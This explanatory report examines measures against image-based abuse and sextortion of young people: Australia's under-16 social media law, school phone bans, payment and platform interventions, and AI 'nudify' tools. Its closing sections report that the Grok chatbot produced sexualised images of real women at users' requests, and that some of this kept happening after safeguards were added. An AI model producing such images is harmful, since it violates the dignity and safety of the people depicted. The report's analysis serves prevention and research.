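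The share of children with accounts fell by about ten percentage points, but the children did not feel they used social media less often. Around three in five still used it at least once a day. About 13% of all the children had given up or lost every restricted account they held, and most of them kept using the platforms without one. Another 5% had an account they hadn't had before.

The growth in messaging matters because people can also send cruel messages and nude pictures that way. Pinterest and BeReal, which were not on the regulator's list, also gained young users. But it is too early to say that the law caused any of this. The first survey fell at the end of the Australian school year and the start of the summer holidays, and the second in term time. The regulator gives that as a possible reason why children reported more homework, and it could also explain some of the extra messaging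 between classmates. The children were also a few months older, and there was no comparison group unaffected by the law.

The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. One parent said a child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". The regulator also suggests a more innocent explanation, that parents were unusually alert just before the law began, when it was all over the news. If the change is real, a girl who is threatened on an app her parents think she has left would have to admit she still uses it before she could tell them about the threat.

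Parents' answers can also be misleading. In a survey of 898 parents between January and February 2026, 31.3% said their child had an account on a restricted platform, down from 49.7% before the law. That 18-point fall is much larger than the ten-point fall in the children's own answers. The parents' children were aged 8 to 15, so the two surveys don't match exactly, but some of the gap probably comes from accounts that parents no longer knew about.

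Independent studies found much the same as the regulator. Pandey's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Shows Limited Early Impact* (2026) reports a British Medical Journal study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of whom still used social media. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes another study, in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account. Their daily use in July 2026 was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is very small, but it suggests that access had not tightened much after the regulator's follow-up in the autumn.

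### What happened to the abuse

The evaluation's three-month survey covered only what the researchers call control-related harms, such as losing sleep because of time online, and found little change in them. It did not cover cyberbullying or image-based abuse. The researchers left questions on other online harms to the six-month survey in June and July 2026. The regulator does not seem to have published those results by early December.

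In January and February 2026, the regulator saw no notable change from a year earlier in the number of complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts.

This is about what one should expect even if keeping children off social media works very well. The share of children using the restricted platforms fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, a relative fall of about 5%. If the regulator had received 100 complaints in those months of 2025 and abuse fell in proportion to use, it would have received 95 in 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. Account holding dropped by a fifth, but even if abuse fell in proportion to that, a drop from 100 complaints to 80 would not be a clear signal.

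The number of complaints could also have changed for reasons other than the law's effect on abuse. Before the law began, organisations warned the regulator that children might stay silent for fear of losing their accounts. eSafety now tells children that it does not pass on their age to the platforms when they complain, but a frightened 13-year-old may not know or believe this. Publicity about the law would increase complaints, because more families would learn that there is a regulator to complain to. And for most of January, Australian children are on summer holidays, away from the classmates who do most of the bullying.

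A weak rule's lack of effect doesn't show that a strict one would do little. Bullies want an audience, so removing most of a school year from a platform could reduce abuse there by a larger proportion than it reduces accounts. But the students might move their quarrels to a messaging app, much as some users of a closed site move to another, and then a strict rule would reduce abuse by less than the fall in accounts suggests. The first months of the Australian law can't show which is more likely, because hardly any children experienced a strict version of it.

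It will also be hard to tell from later surveys whether the law reduced abuse. If 15% of children are cyberbullied, a survey of about 4,000 would probably miss a fall of less than about two percentage points. The law also took effect across Australia on one day, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. They could partly get around this by comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, whom the limit doesn't affect, before and after the law. But the two groups share classrooms and friends, so removing 15-year-olds' accounts might also protect 16-year-olds, and the comparison would then understate the law's effect.

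### What children think everyone else is doing

The law did seem to quickly change children's and parents' views of what was normal. Before it began, 85.1% of the children in the evaluation thought that "most kids my age use social media", compared with 74.0% three months later. The share who thought that children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who said that accounts were common in their child's peer group fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed.

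This is a change in a perceived norm, which is what people believe others do. Beliefs changed much more than behaviour. On any count that includes YouTube, most children were still using social media in March and April, so the belief that weakened was largely correct.

eSafety is careful about the cause. With so few accounts gone, it thinks that the shift may reflect conversations in schools, homes and the media around the time of the law, along with lawsuits against the companies and other countries' plans for similar limits. There is a further possibility. Children may have become quieter about their accounts with one another as well as with their parents, in which case each child would see fewer peers online than there really were.

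If publicity was the cause, the effect may fade as news coverage declines, particularly once children notice that their friends never left. If it lasts, it could help the limit work, because a child has less reason to join a platform that her friends don't seem to use. One child aged 10 to 12 said of the law that "it took the pressure off having what everyone else has". School lessons have tried to relieve similar pressure by telling pupils how few of their classmates send nudes.

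But the belief that changed is about being on social media, not about how to treat people there. A boy can think that fewer of his classmates have accounts and still see nothing wrong with forwarding a girl's picture. The evaluation did not measure attitudes of this kind. There is also no sign yet that children have come to agree with the law. On average, they think the right age for an account is 13.6, while their parents think it is about 15.

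### The case for the limit and the case against

Supporters mostly argue that the first year is too early to judge. The government has compared the limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink before the legal age, but few people conclude that shops should sell them alcohol. On this view, the law's effect on children who were 9 or 10 when it began matters most, because never opening an account is easier than giving one up. The evaluation provides a little evidence for this, since the drop in pressure to conform appeared among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

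A shop assistant asks a young-looking customer for identification, but half of the children who kept their accounts said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. The regulator similarly argues in its own defence that the conditions for the policy to work don't exist yet. That argument is fair for now, but it would become an excuse if the conditions were still missing in 2028, after the evaluation has ended.

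Two challenges to the law reached Australia's High Court in November 2026, one from Reddit and one from a Sydney group called the Digital Freedom Project. Both challengers argue that the law restricts political communication, which Australia's constitution implicitly protects. Reddit also objects on privacy grounds, as ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports. The privacy objection is serious because a platform can't identify under-16s without also checking many adults. The government's lawyers called the law a "modest" step, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026), and the communications minister, Anika Wells, defended it as protecting a child's right to be free from harm.

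Outside the court, the mother of a boy who had been a plaintiff argued for education over restriction. She was afraid of what social media does to young people, but thought the law would leave them ignorant of its dangers. Her argument would be stronger if restricting access ruled out education. Schools can teach 13-year-olds about consent and pictures whether or not they have accounts, and since most still have them, it would be foolish to stop teaching this.

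The fall in parents' awareness is a better objection for anyone concerned with abuse. Children who evade a limit may face the same risks, and fewer adults may know about those risks. With strict enforcement, fewer children would evade the limit, but those who still did would probably be the most secretive.

The government has chosen stricter enforcement. In March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on action by mid-year. In June the government announced it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from companies, including app stores and firms that sell age checks, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, as InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026)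 reports. Wells then said the regulator was preparing to take all five services to the Federal Court, but Stanciuc found it had not yet filed a case. Meta wants phone operating systems or app stores to check ages once for every service. The idea is sensible, but the regulator notes that some platforms that had long called for it have not signed up to the age signal Apple already offers.

### Banning phones at school

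School phone bans are in some ways a better test of taking the technology away than social media age limits, because schools can control phone use much better than platforms can control who signs up. But the bans apply only during the school day, and much online bullying happens in the evening.

The most encouraging study comes from Norway, where schools restricted phones at different times. *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) combines a survey of when middle schools introduced their rules with administrative data on pupils, and tracks outcomes in the years before and after each school's ban. Bullying fell among both girls and boys. Girls also sought less health care for psychological symptoms, and their marks improved.

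Schools banned phones in different years, so a national trend can't easily explain the result. But each school chose its own date, which weakens the evidence. A headteacher who bans phones may be tightening discipline generally. Researchers face the same difficulty in crediting supervision with a fall in bullying. A school might also ban phones after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

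Spain avoids part of this problem, because regional governments made the decision. In *Banning mobile phones in schools*, Pilar Beneito and Óscar Vicente-Chirivella (2022) used synthetic control and difference-in-differences to compare Galicia and Castilla-La Mancha, which had both restricted phones in schools by 2015, with other regions. They found noticeably less bullying among teenagers in both. Spain has only 17 regions, though, so ranking one region's gap against the others can't give a p-value below about 0.06.

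English evidence is less encouraging, though it bears on bullying only indirectly. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use*, compared 1,227 pupils at 30 schools, 20 of which restricted phones. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones less during school hours, but the study found no evidence that they used them less overall or had better mental wellbeing, which was the main outcome. The study looked at schools at a single point in time, so if schools with the worst phone problems adopted the strictest rules, the comparison would hide a benefit.

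Marilyn Campbell, Elizabeth Edwards and colleagues (2024) reviewed 22 studies in *Evidence for and against banning mobile phones in schools* and found little or no conclusive evidence that bans reduce cyberbullying. This doesn't directly contradict the Norwegian and Spanish results, which concern bullying as a whole. A ban could reduce teasing and filming at break but leave evening messages unchanged, and the English figures on total phone use fit that explanation.

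For sexual images, a school phone ban probably helps most when the abuse requires a camera at school, as when a boy films a girl in a changing room. It also stops pupils from showing a picture around the playground, though they can still send it to one another after school. None of these studies counted such cases separately.

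## Why did sextortion need different measures?

School discipline, a friend's disapproval or a visit from the local police can restrain a classmate or a former partner, but they have almost no effect on a stranger abroad who blackmails teenagers for money. App companies, payment firms and the victim's family control most of the measures that can interrupt the blackmail. Reports of sextortion keep rising, and there is little evidence of how many cases any measure has prevented.

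### Two crimes with one name

For a long time, the victims of sextortion were mainly girls, threatened by people who wanted sex, more pictures or a relationship. *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, an analysis of reports to NCMEC, cites estimates that between 3.5% and 5% of people experience sextortion before adulthood, girls more often than boys. A boy who threatens to send his ex-girlfriend's picture to her parents unless she comes back to him is committing this older kind of sextortion. She knows his name, and often his address, so a headteacher or a court can act against him, and their mutual friends can tell him what they think of it. The measures against other image-based abuse also apply to him, with the same weaknesses.

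Financial sextortion mostly targets boys and young men. In the United Kingdom in 2025, boys made 98% of the sextortion reports to Report Remove, a service for children whose nude pictures are circulating, according to The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026). Most were aged 14 to 17. In Australia, men aged 18 to 24 made 803 complaints in the second half of 2025 and women of that age made 79, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*. The regulator passes reports about children to a police-led centre, so its figures may understate how many teenagers are affected. Still, many victims have already left school, so lessons and school rules will not reach them.

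Financial sextortion has not replaced the older form. NCJTC, an American training centre for police and child protection staff, says more than 80,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned sextortion. About 50,000 of those were financial, which leaves some 30,000 with other demands or no demand that NCMEC could identify.

### Where a case can be interrupted

*A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), from the American documentary series FRONTLINE, describes a case that the series reported on with the Associated Press. A teenager sent a nude photo to someone he thought was a girl, who then threatened to send it to his family, friends and boss. He paid $500 and asked whether they were done. The blackmailer replied, "Not just yet." The reporters later met the blackmailer, a student in Lagos in his early twenties.

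Most cases follow a similar course, and each step offers a different chance to stop it.

| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A stranger with a fake profile writes to the victim | Private accounts, limits on messages from strangers, removal of fake accounts |
| Trust | The stranger flirts and moves the chat to another app | Alerts about unfamiliar senders, detection of repeated scripts |
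| Image | The victim sends a nude picture | Nudity detection on the phone, lessons |
| Threat | The stranger threatens to send it to people the victim knows | Hidden follower lists, easy reporting, hash matching |
| Payment | The victim pays, and the stranger may ask for more | Checks by payment firms, advice not to pay |
| Silence | The victim tells nobody | Campaigns, less blame from friends and parents |

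The attitudes of the victim's classmates matter mainly in the last row, because they affect how much he fears exposure and how soon he tells someone. Changing norms therefore plays a smaller role against sextortion than against a boy forwarding a girl's picture, though it may be what matters most for a frightened victim.

Some victims never send a picture. The FBI warned in August 2026 that criminals were breaking into social media accounts to steal intimate images and blackmail the owners, as SC Media's *FBI warns of rising sextortion attacks targeting social media users* (2026) reports. The criminals use leaked passwords, fake login pages and fake customer service messages. A separate password for each account and a second login step would protect these victims better than a lesson about sending nudes.

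### What the counts show

By August 2026, NCMEC had received more than 40,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors that year, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). At that pace, it would receive between 60,000 and 70,000 for the full year, compared with about 50,000 in 2025.

Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) notes that the REPORT Act's wider duties explain part of the 2025 rise. But the law dates from 2024, so it does not explain the further rise in 2026 well, unless companies were slow to comply.

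A single company's decisions also affect the total number of reports. Snapchat once filed more reports than Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, Google and Discord combined, then changed its reporting policy, which was expected to lower later figures, according to News Sniffer's *FBI and NSPCC alarmed at ‘shocking’ rise in online sextortion of children*, an archived news story. Encryption has a similar effect, because a company can't report messages it can't read. NCMEC's reports of all kinds fell by 19% in 2024, and it attributed part of the drop to the spread of encryption, which Meta had just made the default on Facebook Messenger. In Senate testimony, Coffren (2025), who runs NCMEC's exploited children division, said that reports of children in imminent danger were still arriving in large numbers. NCMEC's systems alerted its staff to more than 1,400 urgent reports a day.

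The FBI's sextortion figures cover a largely different group of victims from NCMEC's. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025 and referred about 5,700 of them to NCMEC, according to CyberScoop. That year, its Internet Crime Complaint Center received only 31,254 complaints of every kind from people under 20 (IC3, 2026). If all the sextortion reports came through that centre, well over half were from people aged 20 or over or people who gave no age. Adding the FBI's figure to NCMEC's would mix adult victims with children and count some children twice.

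British numbers are much smaller because Report Remove receives reports only from children who seek it out. It received 394 sextortion reports in 2025, up from about 320 in 2024. The 2026 total passed 394 before the year ended, and boys made 95% of the reports, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. FRONTLINE cites research at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University that found the share of American middle and high school students who say they have been sextorted tripled in a decade to nearly 15%. In Australia, 11.3% of 16- to 18-year-olds had been victims. But Thorn's surveys found no rise between 2023 and 2025. Sextortion of teenagers very probably grew over the ten years, but the surveys don't show how much of the apparent growth since 2023 is real. The school surveys also cover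 every kind of sextortion, so they can't show how fast the financial kind is growing.

### Keeping strangers away

Instagram has made teenagers' accounts private by default since September 2024 and limits who can message them, which makes it harder for blackmailers to contact them. Its owner, Meta, also said that year that it would hide follower lists from accounts that behaved like scammers'. Hiding the list weakens the threat, because a blackmailer who can't see a boy's friends and relatives can't show that he knows where to send the picture. He can still ask the boy for the names or find them on another service, so the protection depends on the boy being careful everywhere.

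Nobody outside Meta can easily check what the changes have achieved. Reports to NCMEC kept rising afterwards, but they might have risen faster without the changes, and the count depends partly on how Meta reports cases.

The limits also apply only where the companies have set them. Adults who complained to eSafety most often named Tinder as the place of first contact, and children most often named TikTok, then Instagram and Snapchat. eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026) says offenders may first contact children in games, which Australia's age limit does not cover, before moving them to encrypted messaging. Even a perfectly enforced limit would miss many victims, because 42% of victims in the Australian survey were sextorted only after they turned 16.

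Snapchat warns users aged 13 to 17 when a message comes from someone who may be a risk, for example because other users have blocked or reported the sender. It told eSafety that 99.64% of the Australian teenagers who received such a warning clicked through to the message, and 0.30% reported or blocked the sender from the warning. This doesn't necessarily mean the warning failed. If most of the strangers were harmless, such as pupils from another school, then opening the message and blocking nobody was usually the right response. Some teenagers may also have read the message and then decided to stop replying, which Snapchat's figures would not include. Snapchat could test the warning by withholding it from a random tenth of the messages that would trigger it and comparing how often teenagers later reported blackmail with and without it.

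After TikTok let users exchange pictures in direct messages in 2025, reports of financial sextortion on TikTok to the Canadian hotline Cybertip.ca rose very steeply, the Associated Press found. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on platform design, and it suggests that the lack of this feature had been protecting some children. But blackmailers may previously have moved the conversation to another app to get the picture and now do everything on TikTok, in which case reports about TikTok would rise steeply with no more victims overall. Comparing total reports across all platforms in Canada with those in a country where TikTok added the feature later would help to tell the two explanations apart.

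TikTok says it reminds users to share pictures only with people they trust. But a boy who is being tricked trusts the girl he thinks he is writing to, so the reminder is of little use to him.

### Spotting the blackmail

eSafety's investigators keep seeing financial blackmailers use the same scripts and images in different cases, so eSafety wants companies to use language analysis. This software scores each conversation by how closely it resembles a known script and passes suspicious conversations to a person. Meta scans for such scripts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, though it covers private messages less fully. Discord tried such software and dropped it because the results were not accurate enough.

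Discord's problem is real. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is sextortion, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one innocent chat in a thousand. In a million chats, it would catch 90 of the 100 sextortion chats and also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Moderators would read many teenagers' private flirtations to find each case. A company can do much better by combining the text with other signs, such as a week-old account that has written to fifty teenagers in a day. These signs also remain visible when chats are encrypted.

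Threats from former partners rarely follow a script, so this kind of detection will do much less against that older form of sextortion. eSafety is more hopeful and thinks language analysis could find some of those cases too.

Reporting buttons should be simpler to get right, but several services had gaps in the second half of 2025. On iMessage, teenagers could report a nude picture that Apple's software had detected, but nobody could report a threat unless a picture had passed through iMessage. Victims who could report might have had to send Apple their own nude. Google received no reports of child sexual exploitation from Google Messages users worldwide in that period. It had only recently added a way to report such abuse there, and the form was long and complicated, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence of how much abuse there was.

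Phones can also check a picture for nudity before it reaches anyone. Apple's software blurs such images, and it is on by default for users whose accounts correctly show that they are under 18. The Internet Watch Foundation wants nudity blocking on teenagers' phones more generally. This would also work in encrypted chats, because the phone checks the picture before encrypting it. A block would stop more pictures than a blur, since a teenager who trusts the person asking will tap past a warning. But it would also stop two 17-year-olds who both want to exchange pictures, and a boy using his parents' old phone would not have it.

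### Money and silence

Blackmailers need a way to collect money, and the Associated Press found that they use gift cards and other people's PayPal accounts to move it across borders. PayPal says it deleted three such accounts soon after they were opened. Payment checks can reduce an offender's income whichever app he used. But a teenager's gift card purchase looks much like any other, and nobody has published how many payments such checks stop.

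Victims are usually told not to pay, and NCMEC advises that paying rarely stops the blackmail. In Thorn's analysis of reports to NCMEC, only 9% described what the victim went through, and 38% of those mentioned a payment. Of the victims who paid, 27% described further demands. The true share could be higher, because victims may report before the next demand arrives or leave later demands out. It could also be lower, because boys whose blackmailer left after one payment may be less likely to report at all. The advice is still sound, since a blackmailer who is paid learns that the victim has money and is frightened.

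Shame keeps many boys from asking for help, and the worst harm happens when victims are isolated. Thorn's *The state of sextortion in 2025* found that one in seven young victims had harmed themselves because of the experience, rising to 28% among LGBTQ+ victims. The American school researchers found that sextorted teenagers were nine times as likely to attempt suicide as others. Some of that gap probably existed beforehand, because a lonely or depressed teenager may be easier to deceive. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, counts more than 60 under-18s worldwide who have killed themselves after financial sextortion since the end of 2021.

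Norm change can help against sextortion by making victims less afraid to tell someone. A boy who believes that his parents will be furious and his classmates will laugh has a strong reason to pay and keep quiet. If he expects sympathy, the threat is much weaker. Among members of the public who report to NCMEC and whose link to the victim is known, 94% are the victim or a parent, and most are the children themselves. Families do report when the child speaks up, so the main obstacle is getting the child to tell someone.

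Campaigns try to make that conversation happen earlier. The United Kingdom's National Crime Agency sent schools a warning about sextortion in April 2024. eSafety launched a campaign for young men in June 2026, and in September NCMEC added a discussion guide for parents to its interactive film, *No Escape Room* (NCMEC, 2026). It is unclear whether any of this works. Evans and colleagues looked for evaluations of measures against sextortion and found none. British reports rose by 23% in the year after the warning, which could mean that more victims came forward or that the crime became more common.

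A good evaluation would measure how quickly victims told someone and whether they paid. It would have to be large. Suppose that 3% of pupils are blackmailed in a year and half of those tell an adult within a day. To detect a rise to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 victims in each group, which means about 13,000 pupils with the campaign and 13,000 without, and more if they assign whole schools to each group. Helplines could gather some evidence at lower cost by asking every caller how long ago the threat began. If the delay before calling shortened soon after a campaign, and only in the regions that had it, the campaign would be the likely reason.

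### Arrests abroad

In 2023 Nigeria extradited two brothers from Lagos to the United States after a 17-year-old Michigan boy they had blackmailed killed himself. They had also blackmailed more than 100 other people, and in 2024 a federal court sentenced each brother to seventeen and a half years in prison. By December 2026, American authorities had arrested or prosecuted dozens of men over sextortion rings in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The US Department of Justice linked 13 offenders directly to the deaths of American children.

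Reports to NCMEC rose in 2025 and again in 2026, so the prosecutions have not visibly reduced the crime. They may still have had an effect, because the reports involve offenders in many countries, and blackmail from Nigeria could have fallen while it grew elsewhere. International Justice Mission, a charity, has traced child sextortion reports to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Counting reports by the offender's country before and after a wave of arrests would be a fairer test.

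Most offenders still run little risk because few cases are solved. The police who take on these cases are stretched. For example, the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation had four agents trying to identify more than 150 child victims (TBI, 2026). An investigator may also need records from an American platform and a payment firm before asking police abroad to find the suspect.

Arrests could still matter a lot if a few people commit most of the crime. When Meta removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts in Nigeria in July 2024, it said that about 2,500 of them belonged to a network of around 20 people, or some 125 accounts each. Someone who runs that many accounts will soon replace the ones he loses, so large removal figures are a poor measure of success, but jailing him stops his use of all of them at once. If 50,000 reports a year came from 500 men, 60 convictions would remove more than a tenth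 of the offenders, but if they came from 20,000 men, the same convictions would have little effect except by deterring others. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many offenders there are.

Money and local opinion both work against fear as a deterrent. More than 90% of Nigerian workers lack a stable, formal job, according to the Associated Press, and songs celebrate the fraudsters. "There is pride," said Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University. The student who blackmailed the Canadian boy told the reporters that he felt bad but that a man has to make money. He had learned the method from friends. Some other beginners live in groups under an experienced fraudster who takes a share.

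The peers whose attitudes might influence the offender are in Lagos. The head of Nigeria's financial crimes commission has called the fraudsters a national shame. A campaign on Nigerian campuses, where some of them learn the fraud, might deter them more than one in an American school, especially if it came with paid work. This is untested, and the campaign would not reach an offender in a compound in Myanmar.

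### Blackmail without a real picture

Blackmailers have never needed a picture to make a threat, and some of those reported to eSafety claimed to have images that they did not have. A victim who had never posed for an intimate image could dismiss such a bluff. AI tools make it much harder to dismiss, because an offender can turn an ordinary photo into a realistic nude and send it with the threat. Alice, a company that sells online safety services, points out that criminals no longer have to build trust and persuade the victim to send intimate material first.

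Several of the safeguards stop working when the offender uses a fake nude. A boy who follows every lesson about nudes can still be sent a fake one of himself, and nudity detection on his phone has nothing to detect because he hasn't sent a picture. Private accounts become more useful, since they hide his holiday photos as well as his friends list from strangers. The later steps hardly change, because the offender still has to make a threat, collect money and rely on the victim's silence.

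A boy blackmailed with a fake may find it easier to tell a parent, because "That isn't me" is less embarrassing to say than "I sent it". But this helps only if he thinks people will believe him, and if his school and the police treat a fake as seriously as a real picture. He can also use hash matching, because the blackmailer has usually just sent him a copy of the image.

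## How much of this applies to sexual images made with AI?

Most of the earlier evidence applies once someone shares an AI-made sexual image, because a convincing fake spreads through a school or a group chat much as a real picture does. Much less of it applies to making the image, which a person can do alone at home. But most people who make one use a website or an app that relies on search engines, app stores and hosting companies, so there are more places to restrict access than there were with cyberbullying. After X restricted its Grok chatbot in January 2026, requests for altered pictures of women fell steeply, although it still produced some sexualised images. The main limit on restriction is that anyone can download and run some image models for free.

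### What is new and what is not

Before AI, an offender needed an intimate picture that someone had trusted him with, or that he had stolen or filmed in secret. A nudify tool needs only an ordinary photo, so lessons about not sending nudes don't protect anyone from it. The images are also cheap. ISD found that most of the tools give new users a few free images, and that some then charge as little as $1 per image.

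Making the image is private too. When a boy forwards a real nude, at least one other person knows. If he makes a fake and keeps it to himself, the girl may never find out, and no teacher, friend or police officer gets a chance to react.

On X, Grok let offenders make and publish an altered image in one step. Previously, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, an offender had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image and then post it somewhere. With Grok, he could reply to a photo a woman had posted with a request, and the chatbot would post the altered picture in the same public thread, where she and her followers could see it.

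The offenders have changed much less. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported that pupils used nudify tools on classmates, according to *It Takes a Forum*, and many more cases must have gone unreported. In the requests that ISD read, men asked for fakes of girlfriends, ex-girlfriends, sisters and cousins, and one wanted pictures of a teacher to endanger her job. Schools and courts can reach these offenders as easily as they can reach people who leak real pictures.

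Strangers are a bigger part of the problem than they used to be, though, because they can use any public photo. Fontana and colleagues estimated that content creators, celebrities and private individuals each made up about a quarter of the people Grok sexualised. Those shares are rough, because the software's categories matched the researchers' only 52% of the time. Still, a woman with a public profile now faces offenders who have never met her and don't care what her friends think of them.

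### How common it is and what people think of it

The ten-country survey that measured sextortion also asked about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to being offenders. In a survey of Americans aged 13 to 20 that Thorn published in 2025, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% said they had made one of someone else. The victim figures are probably too low, because people can report only the fakes they know about. No survey seems to have tracked the share of victims over several years with the same question, so we can't reliably infer how fast the abuse is growing from the growth in tools and news stories.

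Most people already disapprove of sexual images made with AI. Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making one and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more accepting of seeking such images out. Fontana and colleagues note that attitudes also varied with gender and with views on sexual consent.

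A campaign against making fakes therefore has fewer minds to change than one might expect. People who make them to humiliate someone presumably know that the victim and most other people object. Viewers may be a better audience, because a boy who makes a fake for status gets that status from the friends who look at it, and they may not think they are doing anything wrong. The evidence for this leniency toward viewing is thin, because it comes from only 315 people answering hypothetical questions.

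### Where people get the tools

In March 2026, ISD found 181 websites that would turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image or video. A web analytics company estimated that the sites together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and that the busiest had 9 million. Someone who visited four of the sites counts as four visitors and may not have made anything, so the total measures interest rather than abuse.

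In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 such services. Interest has probably grown since then, but we can't calculate a growth rate from the two totals because ISD counted five times as many sites.

The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. They came by these routes:

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
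| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

A direct visit usually means someone typed the address, used a bookmark or followed a link that the analytics company couldn't trace. Many of these people must have visited before. Adverts and social media links account for only about 6% of visits, but some people who first arrive that way may later return directly, so removing the adverts and links could reduce visits by more than 6%.

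Companies have mostly acted on adverts for nudify tools when outsiders pointed them out. ISD found the same advert for one tool more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta bans promoting such tools. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says that Indicator's reporting led to the removal of thousands of adverts and helped persuade Meta to sue a company behind a network of tools.

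Search engines could do more. When ISD searched for nudify tools on Britain's three most popular search engines, each returned links to them on the first page of results. ISD also asked six AI chatbots, including Grok, for a list of such tools, and all six refused.

The sites also depend on a few suppliers. Cloudflare, a large American company that speeds up and protects websites, served about 58% of the 181 sites, and one other company served another 16%. ISD says there is no sign that these companies knew how the sites used their services. A closer look at 28 of the sites found at least 12 groups, with the sites within each seeming to share an operator. So a few decisions could disrupt much of the market, at least for a while. But operators keep spare sites and can change suppliers quickly. Some also take card payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for banks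 to see what the customer is buying.

### Banned apps on sale

Apple and Google both ban apps that undress people in photos. But in January 2026, Google's store had 55 such apps and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both, according to *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* by the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies. The project tested the apps on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist. After the companies received the list, Google removed 31 of the apps and Apple said it had removed 28.

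The apps had 705 million downloads in total, but that is a poor measure of abuse because many were general photo editors, video makers or face-swapping apps. Most people who downloaded them may never have used them to undress anyone in an image.

Later in 2026 the Tech Transparency Project typed seven search terms into each store and tested the first ten results for each. Its report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, found that about 40% of the apps could show a woman nude or scantily clad (18 of 46 at Apple and 20 of 49 at Google). The stores also ran adverts for some of these apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them, and 31 were rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven. Two apps from the January list no longer produced nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini.

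By June, the searches ISD had used to find nudify apps in March returned none in either store. Exposure therefore seems to have worked against apps that advertise what they do. It works less well against general editors without safeguards, because the store has to test an app to learn that the safeguards are missing. The project found these apps by testing fewer than a hundred, which is little enough work that Apple or Google could do it every month without waiting for a journalist to contact them.

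### Grok as a test of restriction

xAI, the company behind Grok, added image editing to the chatbot on X in December 2025. Within weeks users had made about 3 million sexualised images, by a campaign group's estimate. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), a British alliance of women's organisations, turned this into around 3 million women and children victimised, but the estimate counted images, and one woman can appear in many of them.

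X faced pressure from several sources at once. British and EU regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia blocked Grok. Three American senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to drop the X and Grok apps, according to the Tech Transparency Project. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it added safeguards against editing photos of people to put them in revealing clothes.

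ISD counted more than 428,000 public posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were from the last days of December to 11 January. The count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The curbs may not be the only cause of this fall. The peak coincided with the heaviest news coverage, and the craze might have passed anyway. Some users may also have moved to private tools, where nobody could count their requests.

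Requests are also a poor measure of what Grok produced. Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring its output by collecting about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 50,041 of those they could check. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people made at a user's request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The remaining 1,469 are 2.9% of the conversations with images, or about 40 a day in the sample alone.

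So the safeguards were still failing in some cases more than a month after X introduced them. The category is broad and includes a request to put Donald Trump in a bunny costume, but in 42% of the confirmed cases the user had asked Grok to remove clothing or show more skin. Fontana and colleagues collected no data from before the safeguards, so their study can't show how much the safeguards reduced the abuse.

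Nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases, or about 34 each, and the 170 with more than one case accounted for 56%. X could find these repeat users in its own records, and suspending them would have removed more than half of the cases in this sample, at least until they opened new accounts.

The supplier also has to control what other companies do with its model. The Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's own app would not undress women, but another developer's app that used Grok to generate images would. That developer said he had not known Grok could produce such pictures, and he tightened the settings.

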